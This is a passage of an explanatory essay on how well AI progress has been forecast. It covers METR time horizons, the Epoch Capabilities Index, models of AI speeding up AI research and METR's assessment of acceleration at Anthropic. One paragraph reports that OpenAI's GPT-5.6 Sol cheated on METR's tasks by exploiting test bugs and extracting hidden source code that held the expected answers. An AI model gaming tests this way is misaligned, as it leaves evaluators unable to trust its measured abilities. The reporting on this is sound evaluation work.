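| Code merged at Anthropic, May 2026 | More than 80% | Nearly right, but at least eight months late |
| Code at major technology companies, public figures | 25–30% | Wrong by a wide margin |
| Commits on GitHub, early 2026 | About 4% from Claude Code alone | A minimum, because people also use other AI tools |

Amodei didn't limit his prediction to Anthropic, so it's fair to judge it on code in general. But it was a better guide to how quickly AI companies would hand their own programming over to AI than a forecast of little change.

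### Does six months mean eighteen?

Todd thinks company leaders were only slightly too optimistic over the past 18 months. In his view, assuming that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have been more accurate.

Amodei's prediction fits this rule if only Anthropic's code counts. A prediction about mathematics also fits it, though it didn't come from a company leader. Before 2025 began, Aidan McLau, an AI researcher, gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. OpenAI announced a solution from an internal system about eight months after the year ended. McLau's error was much smaller than that of the surveyed researchers, whose median date was about 2054. Todd also names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few people who expected the result.

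The rule is ambiguous for promises of more than six months, because eighteen months is both three times as long as six and a year longer. When the promised date is distant, tripling the wait gives a much later deadline than adding a year. One example is Anthropic's March 2025 forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave it about a 6% chance of coming true.

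| Promise | Original deadline | A year late | Three times the wait | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: 90% of code | September 2025 | September 2026 | September 2026 | More than 80% at Anthropic by May 2026 |
| Musk: AGI "next year" | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | Early 2029 | No agreement that AGI exists |
| Ford: cars without pedals | End of 2021 | End of 2022 | 2032 | Ford closed its driverless venture in 2022 |
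| Anthropic: powerful AI | Early 2027 | Early 2028 | Early 2031 | Not yet due |

Adding a year is clearly not enough for Ford. Tripling the wait could still turn out right in every row, but the rule is of little use if it means waiting until 2032 to judge Ford's promise. Todd's correction is reasonable for short promises about what an AI company will do with its own systems, but the evidence for applying it to longer promises or other industries is poor.

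### Grading *AI 2027*

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project compared the 2025 predictions in its detailed scenario, *AI 2027*, with what had happened. For each quantity, it estimated the pace of actual progress as a percentage of the predicted pace, so 50% would mean progress at half the predicted speed. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the overall pace at about 65% and found most of the qualitative predictions on pace.

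The largest shortfalls were in coding and research. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score rose only about a fifth as much, to 74.5%. The group also lowered its estimate of how much AI sped up AI research. OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than predicted, to about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

The overall grade depends heavily on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, so the group averaged within each category and then across categories, which gave 58–66%. Averaging the individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The result for METR's time horizons, the length of coding task that AI can complete, varied even more with the forecast used for comparison. Progress was 66% as fast as on a graph the group had published, which contained an error,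 and 104% as fast as on a central trajectory from the group's original model.

A later grade, which Todd cites, puts progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. The scenario came out in April 2025 and had AI take over coding about 21 months later, at the start of 2027. At 65% of that pace, it would take 32 months and happen at the end of 2027. At 70–90%, it would happen between March and October 2027. These dates assume that progress keeps the same ratio to the scenario's pace, which is doubtful because the scenario itself speeds up.

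The group graded its own predictions, but it published all of them in a spreadsheet that anyone can check. Its members' median dates were later than the scenario's, so they should have expected a pace somewhat below 100%.

### Programmers who thought they were faster

Experts can also overestimate existing AI. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial at METR with 16 experienced programmers. Each programmer listed real tasks from a software project they knew well and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose whether to allow AI on each task. The 246 tasks took two hours on average.

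The programmers expected AI to shorten their work by 24%, but the work took 19% longer with AI. Even after the trial, they believed AI had saved them 20% of their time. Forecasts from outside experts, who had read a detailed description of the study, were further off. The table applies each percentage to a task that would take an hour without AI.

| Forecast or result | Change in time | Time for a one-hour task |
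|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 37 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 37 minutes |
| Programmers' forecast | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured in early 2025 | +19% | 71 minutes |

Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible causes and found evidence that five contributed to the slowdown. They warn against applying the result to other settings. These programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects had over a million lines of code and strict standards. Someone with that much experience of a project has less to gain from an assistant that lacks that context. The size of the effect is also uncertain because the study had so few participants. The confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer.

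METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. The original programmers now took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more), but both intervals include no effect.

METR thinks the true gain is probably larger. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30–50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore missed many of the cases in which AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and some people ran several AI agents at once, which made their working time hard to measure. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the data suggests "material acceleration" from newer models, but in its longer account METR calls the same data very weak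 evidence of how much the speed has increased.

The first trial remains the better evidence about forecasting, because it compared predictions with a randomised measurement. It also casts doubt on people's reports of their own gains. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later. METR's staff reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew the trial's findings.

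### Which way the errors go

The same forecasters can expect too little of AI in one area and too much in another. In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, and 69 of its 111 questions had clear answers by June 2023. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, recorded where each result fell in the forecasters' distribution. Across all the questions, the results were spread evenly from the bottom of the distributions to the top, as they should be if forecasters have no bias.

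Forecasters expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies, but this could easily be due to chance. When forecasters were too optimistic, they were often very wrong. The result fell below their 10th percentile more often than between their 10th and 50th percentiles, though well-calibrated forecasts would have four times as many results in the second range as in the first.

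Prieto doubts that all of these questions measured AI progress. One used a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in any six months depends on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also closed before ChatGPT or soon after it.

Alexander's 2023 review of the 2016 survey of AI researchers found a similar balance. *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the survey's median dates for 32 milestones with what had happened, and found six dates too early and six too late. The count depends on how one treats misses of a year or less. AI transcribed speech, wrote simple programs and answered open-ended questions sooner than the researchers expected. It was late to fold laundry, handle telephone banking and beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds. The 2022 survey was much less accurate on the same list. Nine milestones arrived before their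 predicted dates, some of them before the survey took place, and none arrived late.

Forecasters sometimes expect too much on benchmark scores, as they did on SWE-bench Verified. Planned Obsolescence's predictions for 2025 were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. But tests do favour fast progress, because only the best system counts, its developers can work on that one test, and a few mistakes barely lower the score.

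A product has to work almost every time. A driverless car that met 20 difficult situations a day and handled 99% of them correctly would make a mistake every five days. Raising the figure to 99.9% would add less than one percentage point to a test score but cut mistakes to one every 50 days, which is still far too often. Someone who judges by the score will think the car is nearly ready when most of the work remains.

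AI's use in the economy is harder to predict. Revenue can rise quickly even where adoption is slow, because a few companies spend heavily. Some forecasts can't be scored. Intelligibberish notes that the World Economic Forum predicted in 2020 that automation would displace 85 million jobs by 2025, but no official statistics count jobs lost to automation.

Forecasts of distant milestones give the least information, because until a milestone is reached, only the forecasts that were too early can be proven wrong. This was true of forecasts about AI and the Millennium Prize problems until September 2026. McLau's prediction had failed, but nobody could yet count the researchers' date of 2054 as a mistake.

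## Extending a measured trend

Many of the forecasts that were too low came from people who judged a test by how hard it looked. A forecaster can instead plot past results, fit a line and extend it. This requires a measure that stays useful over time, and most benchmarks don't, because AI goes from failing nearly every problem to solving nearly all of them within a few years. METR's **time horizon** has stayed useful for longer because it puts easy and hard tasks on a single scale, the time a skilled person needs to do them.

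### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a set of 228 tasks. Most come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt the tasks as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has no reliable times, so it uses experts' estimates. It then runs an AI model six times on each task, and a program scores the results.

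Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. In a simple form, the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (L / H₅₀)^k)

where p is the chance of success, L is the time a person needs for the task, H₅₀ is the 50% time horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When L equals H₅₀, p is one half. The 80% horizon is the length at which p is 0.8.

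Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. If the 50% horizon were exactly 16 hours, k would be about 0.84, and the curve would give the model's horizon at any other success rate.

| Chance of success | Length of task for a person |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3.1 hours |
| 95% | 29 minutes |
| 99% | 4 minutes |

The last two rows are only illustrations. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result. But the table shows why Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects to headlines about a 16-hour horizon. A 50% success rate is a low standard for most work, and a graph based on it doesn't show whether a model is reliable.

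The hours in a time horizon measure how hard a task is, not how long an AI agent works on it. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person. An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks overall, but its success rate can vary widely from task to task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of a little over two hours in METR's original measurements. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

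### From 12 hours to a working month

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, found that the longest horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If the doubling continues at a fixed pace, the horizon at a later date is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

where H₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the time since then, d is the doubling time and H(t) is the forecast. To find when the horizon will reach some length H, a forecaster turns the formula round, so that t = d × log₂(H/H₀).

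Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. A working month is about 167 hours (a 2,000-hour year divided by 12), which is about 13.9 times as long, or 3.8 doublings. The projected date of a one-month horizon depends on how long each doubling takes, and METR estimated three different doubling times from three periods.

| Models in the trend | Doubling time | 50% horizon reaches 167 hours | 80% horizon reaches 167 hours |
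|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | February 2028 | May 2029 |
| 2023 onwards | 131 days | June 2027 | April 2028 |
| 2024 onwards | 89 days | January 2027 | September 2027 |

Many people use a doubling time of four months, a round figure close to the middle row. It gives May 2027 for the 50% horizon and March 2028 for the 80% horizon. The 80% dates start from Mythos's 80% horizon of 3.1 hours in April 2026, which is 5.75 doublings short of a working month. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays the milestone by 8 to 15 months, depending on the doubling time.

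This assumes that both horizons double at the same pace. METR says their trends are very similar, but readers of *METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 forum post, pointed out that the 80% horizon had recently grown more slowly. But the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours on 20 April and had roughly doubled by 8 May, when METR added Mythos to its chart.

### Running out of long tasks

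The dates in the table look more exact than the measurements they are based on. Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five tasks in the set take 16 hours or longer. To measure a model's horizon, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it completes, because a model that solves almost everything could have a horizon of almost any length.

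This had already happened with Opus 4.6. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it would reach a working month in October 2027 starting from 5 hours, or in July 2026 starting from 66 hours. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". Since May, METR has marked every value above 16 hours as unreliable.

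Cheating made the next measurement less reliable. METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its measured horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated those attempts. That gap is more than four and a half doublings, or about 18 months of progress at the four-month pace. METR doesn't regard any of the values as a reliable measure of the model's ability.

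The choice of tasks affects the estimates even for models that are easy to measure. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new set is better and that the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake, after it had calculated the doubling times in the table.

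By the autumn nobody had a trustworthy figure for the time horizon of the best models. One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* (2026) mentioned studies that suggested 17 weeks of human work or more. In November *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer tasks. Citing the update, The Information's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks of about one working week and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. The 17-week estimate is about four doublings above the one-week estimate.

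### Clean tasks and messy work

METR designs its tasks so that a newcomer can start without any background and a program can mark the result, which is true of little real work. The original paper scored each task for messiness on a scale from 0 to 16, and Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that the longer tasks averaged 3.2 and none scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. METR found that AI did worse on the messier tasks, and much worse when people judged its work as a whole instead of running an automatic test.

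Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes further and says it is hard to name anything of substance that we can learn from the graph. He adds that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. This is a serious problem for the horizons in hours, but less so for the doubling time. If every human time were twice too long, every horizon would be too, and the slope of the line would stay the same. The slope would change only if the percentage error grew or shrank with task length, which is possible because METR mostly estimated the longest times and measured more of the short ones.

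The forecast date is also later for messy work than for clean tasks. Naam estimated a horizon of 16 minutes for real work inside OpenAI, and reaching a working month at 80% success would take 9.3 more doublings. At four months per doubling, that would happen in late 2029, compared with March 2028 on METR's tasks. Naam thinks even late 2029 is too early, because the horizon for OpenAI's own tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend implies.

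METR's November update tried to measure judgement directly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations in one test, and METR's researchers found none of the evaluations useful. Even so, the best models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on this task within a year. In another test, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, so there may be no trend to extend for the work that matters most to an AI company.

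METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined other kinds of work, such as self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential growth in time horizons from very different starting points. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

Forecasters haven't agreed on a horizon length that would count as AGI. The original paper said only that, if its results carried over to real software work, AI would automate many month-long software tasks within five years. According to Second Thoughts, many people misread this as a forecast of AGI in five years. METR itself says an eight-hour horizon wouldn't let AI take over all jobs, partly because the eight hours are how long a new hire or outside contractor would take, and someone who knows the project works faster. To get a date for AGI from the trend, a forecaster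 has to choose a horizon length and justify it on other grounds.

### A broader measure of progress

The **Epoch Capabilities Index** (ECI) depends less on any one set of tasks. Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks into one score for each model, so it can compare old and new models even if they were tested on different benchmarks. GPT-4, released in March 2023, has a score of 125.8, compared with 150 for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 167 for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026).

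Epoch AI found that the best score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, at roughly 15 points a year. It rose at about 16 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, so public models have kept to the faster pace without clearly exceeding it. But thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* argues that unreleased models show a further acceleration.

The two trends fit together well. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. Fifteen points a year therefore means three doublings, or one every four months. Before April 2024 the index rose by about eight points a year, which means a doubling every seven and a half months. Both results are close to METR's own, but they are weaker confirmation than they seem because the rule comes from the models METR tested, and AI companies work hard on mathematics and coding, which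 raise scores on both measures.

### Reasons to expect more of the same

The best argument for extending the trend is that doing so has worked. One Useful Thing calls the gains "startlingly regular" and counts eight doublings between GPT-4 and the point where METR's old tasks ran out. People had many plausible reasons to expect a slowdown during that time. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd recalls that the faster trend began just when people were saying that training ever larger models had stopped producing gains.

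An exponential curve also fitted METR's data for models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. METR rejects the S-shaped logistic curve because it has seen no slowdown, but that doesn't rule the curve out, since logistic growth looks exponential until it gets fairly near its ceiling. If the ceiling were a horizon of 1,000 hours, growth at 40 hours would have slowed by only 4%, too little to detect in measurements this noisy.

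Todd reports that many people expect progress to speed up instead, because a model that can plan and correct its own mistakes over several weeks may need few new skills to keep going for several months. A reader of his post replied that people don't develop that way, since a junior programmer who can build a large feature in a few weeks can't necessarily direct a project with a million lines of code.

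### What could slow it down

Computing power is the most obvious limit. *METR Time Horizons* cites research that found it growing by three to four times a year, and Todd says its price used to fall by about 30% a year. If the largest training run needs 3.5 times as much computing power each year and the price keeps falling by 30%, the run costs 2.45 times as much each year. A run that costs $1 billion now would cost about $36 billion in four years, or $150 billion if the price stopped falling. Todd found that the price rose by 30% over four months in early 2026.

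So far companies have been able to pay. By Todd's figures, the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, faster than the 2.45 times the calculation requires. But continuing to scale up after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars, according to the forum post. Electricity is a related limit because power plants and grid connections often take several years to build, while a company can order more chips within a year.

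The faster trend since 2024 may also have had a temporary cause. AI companies began using **reinforcement learning** heavily, in which a model practises on problems and learns from its successes. Raising its share of a company's training budget tenfold, from 1% to 10%, cost little, but another tenfold increase would take the whole budget. After that, spending on reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the budget does. *METR Time Horizons* therefore forecast that the doubling time would return to about seven months in 2026 or 2027.

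Suitable practice material may also run short. Outside coding and mathematics, success is often poorly defined or slow to confirm, as when choosing a new research direction, which makes reinforcement learning harder to use. More computing power alone doesn't solve that problem.

Finally, a model may be able to do a task but cost more than a person. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, starting from a version that volunteers had already made very fast. People spent about $2,500 on each further 1% of speed, mostly on ideas that failed. METR estimated the largest budget at which each AI was better value than a person, and the estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300. A time horizon doesn't reflect these costs because it measures only whether a model succeeds.

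None of these limits has clearly begun to slow progress. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, which studied Anthropic's internal data between August and October, saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. METR said it wasn't confident of this, and its understanding of the obstacles had changed several times during the study.

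### Choosing where the line starts

Forecasters who fit a trend to every model since 2019 assume that the faster pace since 2024 was temporary, while those who start in 2024 assume it will last and have fewer models to go on. The data can't show which start date is better, because that depends on what caused the change and whether that cause will persist.

*I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast, made early in 2026, of the best 50% horizon at the end of that year. The starting point was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, and the trend since 2019 pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours. Because progress might have sped up, the author raised the median to 24 hours, with a one in five chance of more than 40. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. A four-month doubling time from the same starting point would have given nearly 50 hours by the end of the year.

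Starting again from Opus 4.6, the three trends give different forecasts for September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

| Models in the trend | Doubling time | Forecast for September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 25 hours |
| 2023 onwards | 131 days | 36 hours |
| 2024 onwards | 89 days | 62 hours |

The reported working week is about 40 hours, closest to the middle row. This single comparison is only weak evidence against the long-run trend and the fastest one, because METR changed its tasks between the two measurements and the 12 hours for Opus 4.6 could easily have been 8 or 20.

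Going from 40-hour tasks in September to tasks that take a working month requires just over two doublings. If each doubling takes the reported 3.6 months, models would reach month-long tasks in April 2027. If the doubling time immediately returned to 196 days, they would reach them in October 2027, only six months later. The assumed pace matters more for longer tasks. Models would reach tasks that take a working year, or 2,000 hours, around May 2028 at the faster pace and September 2029 at the slower one.

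## Modelling AI that speeds up AI research

Extending a trend line assumes that the past pace of progress will continue. If AI is one cause of that pace, the pace will change as AI improves, so forecasters need to model the feedback loop in which AI helps a company build better AI sooner. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress at the current rate into months. The same loop fades out under slightly different assumptions.

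### The loop in one equation

Economists often describe research with an equation of this kind:

g = c × L^λ / A^β

Here A is the ability of AI systems, g is the rate at which A grows, L is the amount of research labour and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps. It is usually below 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as A rises.

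When people do all the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. When AI does all of it, L depends on A. If software that is twice as good does twice as much research on the same chips, L rises in step with A, and the equation becomes

g = c × A^(λ − β)

Each doubling of ability then multiplies the speed of progress by 2^(λ − β). Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β, because the extra AI labour more than makes up for the harder problems, and slows down if β is larger. In the table, λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes 12 months.

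| β | Change in speed with each doubling | Fifth doubling takes | Tenth doubling takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 15% faster | 6.9 months | 3.4 months |
| 0.6 | none | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.8 | 13% slower | 21 months | 42 months |

The doubling times in the top row add up to less than eight years, no matter how many doublings occur. This is the singular growth Ord describes, though the time needed to train a model would interrupt it. In the bottom row, progress slows down even though AI does all of the research. Estimates of the two exponents are too rough to determine which row is closest to the truth.

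The second equation applies only once AI has replaced human researchers. Until then, a better model adds to L but does not determine it, so the loop is weaker than the table suggests.

### Why twice the productivity isn't twice the progress

If AI made every researcher at a company twice as productive, progress wouldn't double, partly because experiments need chips. Someone who writes code in half the time still has to wait for the same training runs. Automation is also uneven, so the tasks AI can't do end up taking most of the working day, as in the earlier example where even instant coding made a project only 2.5 times as fast. And someone has to judge which experiments are worth running, a skill called **research taste**. This skill matters more when chips are scarce, because a bad idea uses computing power that could have gone to a better one.

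Companies improve their models through more training compute as well as better research, and more productive researchers do little to speed up the growth in compute. Suppose a company gets half of its progress from extra training compute and half from better software. If its software research depends equally on labour and chips, the speed of that research rises with the square root of labour.

| Productivity of staff | Speed of software research | Speed of overall progress |
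|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 5.8 times | 2.4 times | 1.7 times |
| 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |

At this company, doubling staff productivity speeds up progress by only a fifth, and speeding up progress 1.7-fold requires staff to be nearly six times as productive. The exact figures depend on the invented shares, but they show why Lifland and colleagues call a 1.7-fold acceleration of progress a much bigger deal than a 1.7-fold gain in productivity.

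"Productive" also needs a definition. Anthropic suggested in spring 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had made its staff about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes this literally to mean that Anthropic would be equally happy to lose all AI assistance if its technical staff could instead do all their work, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Redwood Research considered a gain of that size very unlikely. A programmer can honestly report a fourfold gain on the tasks she gives to AI while her whole job speeds up much less, and she may not have done some of those tasks without AI.

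### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's simulation uses these ideas to estimate dates. It starts with estimates of how many researchers AI companies employ and how much computing power they have for training and for experiments, now and in future years. At each step, it combines coding labour and computing power into a rate of experiments, then multiplies that by research taste to get a rate of useful research. This research makes the software more efficient. More efficient software and larger training runs produce better AI, which adds to coding labour and research taste at the next step.

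The simulation has three stages. In the first, AI automates coding, ending with the automated coder. The AI Futures Project estimates when this milestone will arrive by extending METR's time horizons to the length it thinks an automated coder would need. In the second stage, AI's research taste improves to match that of the best human researchers, producing the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). In the third, the intelligence explosion, AI advances through TED-AI to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

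The forecast dates depend largely on a handful of parameters, including the time horizon an automated coder needs, how well extra coding labour can substitute for scarce chips, how fast AI's research taste improves and how fast ideas get harder to find. Some of these are almost impossible to measure. For example, the simulation assumes that a top researcher, about three standard deviations above the average, gets roughly 3.7 times as much from each experiment as an average one. Extending this rule to nine standard deviations gives 3.7³, or about 51 times as much. No human researcher is anywhere near that level, so nobody can check whether the rule holds there.

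*AI 2027* used earlier and simpler models. One set estimated when AI would match the best programmers, and another estimated how much faster research would go after that. The scenario follows a fictional company, and its plot depends on a "progress multiplier", which is how many times faster AI makes research. Kokotajlo and Alexander had the multiplier reach ten in 2027, shortly before the company creates a superhuman AI researcher. The multiplier covers only progress in algorithms, so a multiplier of ten would make the company's overall progress 5.5 times as fast.

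When the group replaced these models in December 2025, its forecast dates moved later, largely because it had come to expect smaller speedups before AI could do all the coding. METR (2026) also addressed the period before full automation in its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, objecting that the company's argument missed the possibility of a substantial acceleration during that time. By the autumn, the best evidence came from that period.

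### The companies' own figures

AI companies publish several measures of how much their AI contributes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude writes most of the company's merged code, and that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had earlier. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code but not its quality. Tom's Hardware relays two more figures. Claude succeeded on 76% of the hardest and least specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In a recurring test of how much faster a model can make some training code run, the speedup rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026.

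Nobody outside Anthropic has audited these numbers. The 52-fold result measures the improvement to a piece of test code. Engineers have presumably already tuned the code for the company's real training runs, so Claude has much less to gain there.

METR researcher Kwa (2026) tried to work out what an eightfold increase in code implies for a researcher's output. He assumed that a line of code is now as good and as concise as it was before 2025. Under that assumption, every standard economic model he tried implied that coding agents more than double a researcher's output. The assumption is the weak point, because an agent that writes three lines where a person would write one triples the count without doing more work. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

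In September, Anthropic published a measure that is closer to research itself. The company sorted its AI research and development work by how automated it was, and found that Claude "led" less than 1% of the work in February and 26% in August, under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings.

### METR inside Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They published their conclusions on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about 15 employees and took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models for the work.

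Few outsiders have seen so much of an AI company's data. According to thezvi, the data included test scores for unreleased models, the computing power used for training in many areas, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. From all the evidence, most of the staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. This range is wider than the confidence interval because it also allows for the index being misleading.

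Anthropic had estimated 1.7 in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic hadn't yet released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these models finished training between July and October.

METR is confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute. It guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from AI, and thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI mostly assists people and seldom contributes entirely on its own, although METR saw some signs that this would soon change.

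The employees' own estimates were far higher. In informal Slack polls, those using the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR regards the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because individual gains don't produce an equal gain for the company. The twelvefold figure is still consistent with a doubling of overall progress, since staff at the invented company above would speed up progress 2.2 times if they really were 12 times as productive.

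Because it had seen no major obstacle in the year ahead, METR also concluded that there was a significant risk of still faster acceleration.

### A jump or a steeper line

METR's estimate of 1.9 depends on analytical choices. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR suggests that the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's early scores were too low, which would make later growth look steeper than it was, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

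A single large improvement could also look like a faster pace. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examines the leap from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview two months later, and considers explanations other than AI's help with research, including tuning to internal tests and an unusually large increase in compute. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways in *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate matched the points quite well, but a jump with no change in the growth rate didn't.

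These readings of the graph lead to different forecasts. METR's recent trend rises by about 29 points a year, so the earlier one rose by about 15.

| Reading of the past year | Gain over the next year if it is right |
|---|---|
| Growth became 1.9 times as fast | 29 points |
| A jump, then growth 1.63 times as fast | 25 points |
| A jump only | 15 points |

The top two rows are close, so a forecaster who accepts that growth has become faster doesn't need to decide how much of the year's gain was a jump. The feedback loop would lead us to expect the growth rate to rise again, but none of the rows allows for that.

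The index has other weaknesses. It consists of tasks that are easy to check, which are the tasks AI companies best know how to train models for. If progress on less well-defined work has been slower, the index exaggerates the acceleration. Anthropic may also have progressed unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. However, METR notes that some growth rates had recently risen further and that the index has sometimes understated how much a new model changes real work. The measurement covers only Anthropic, and METR hasn't repeated it at OpenAI or Google.

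### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic was allowed to redact any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was free to share its broadest conclusions and to say whether they depended on the redacted material. According to thezvi, the full version was about 100 pages long.

The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement defending them by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but thought that explaining exactly what drives the speedup would show others how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said Anthropic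 would publish its own analysis within weeks.

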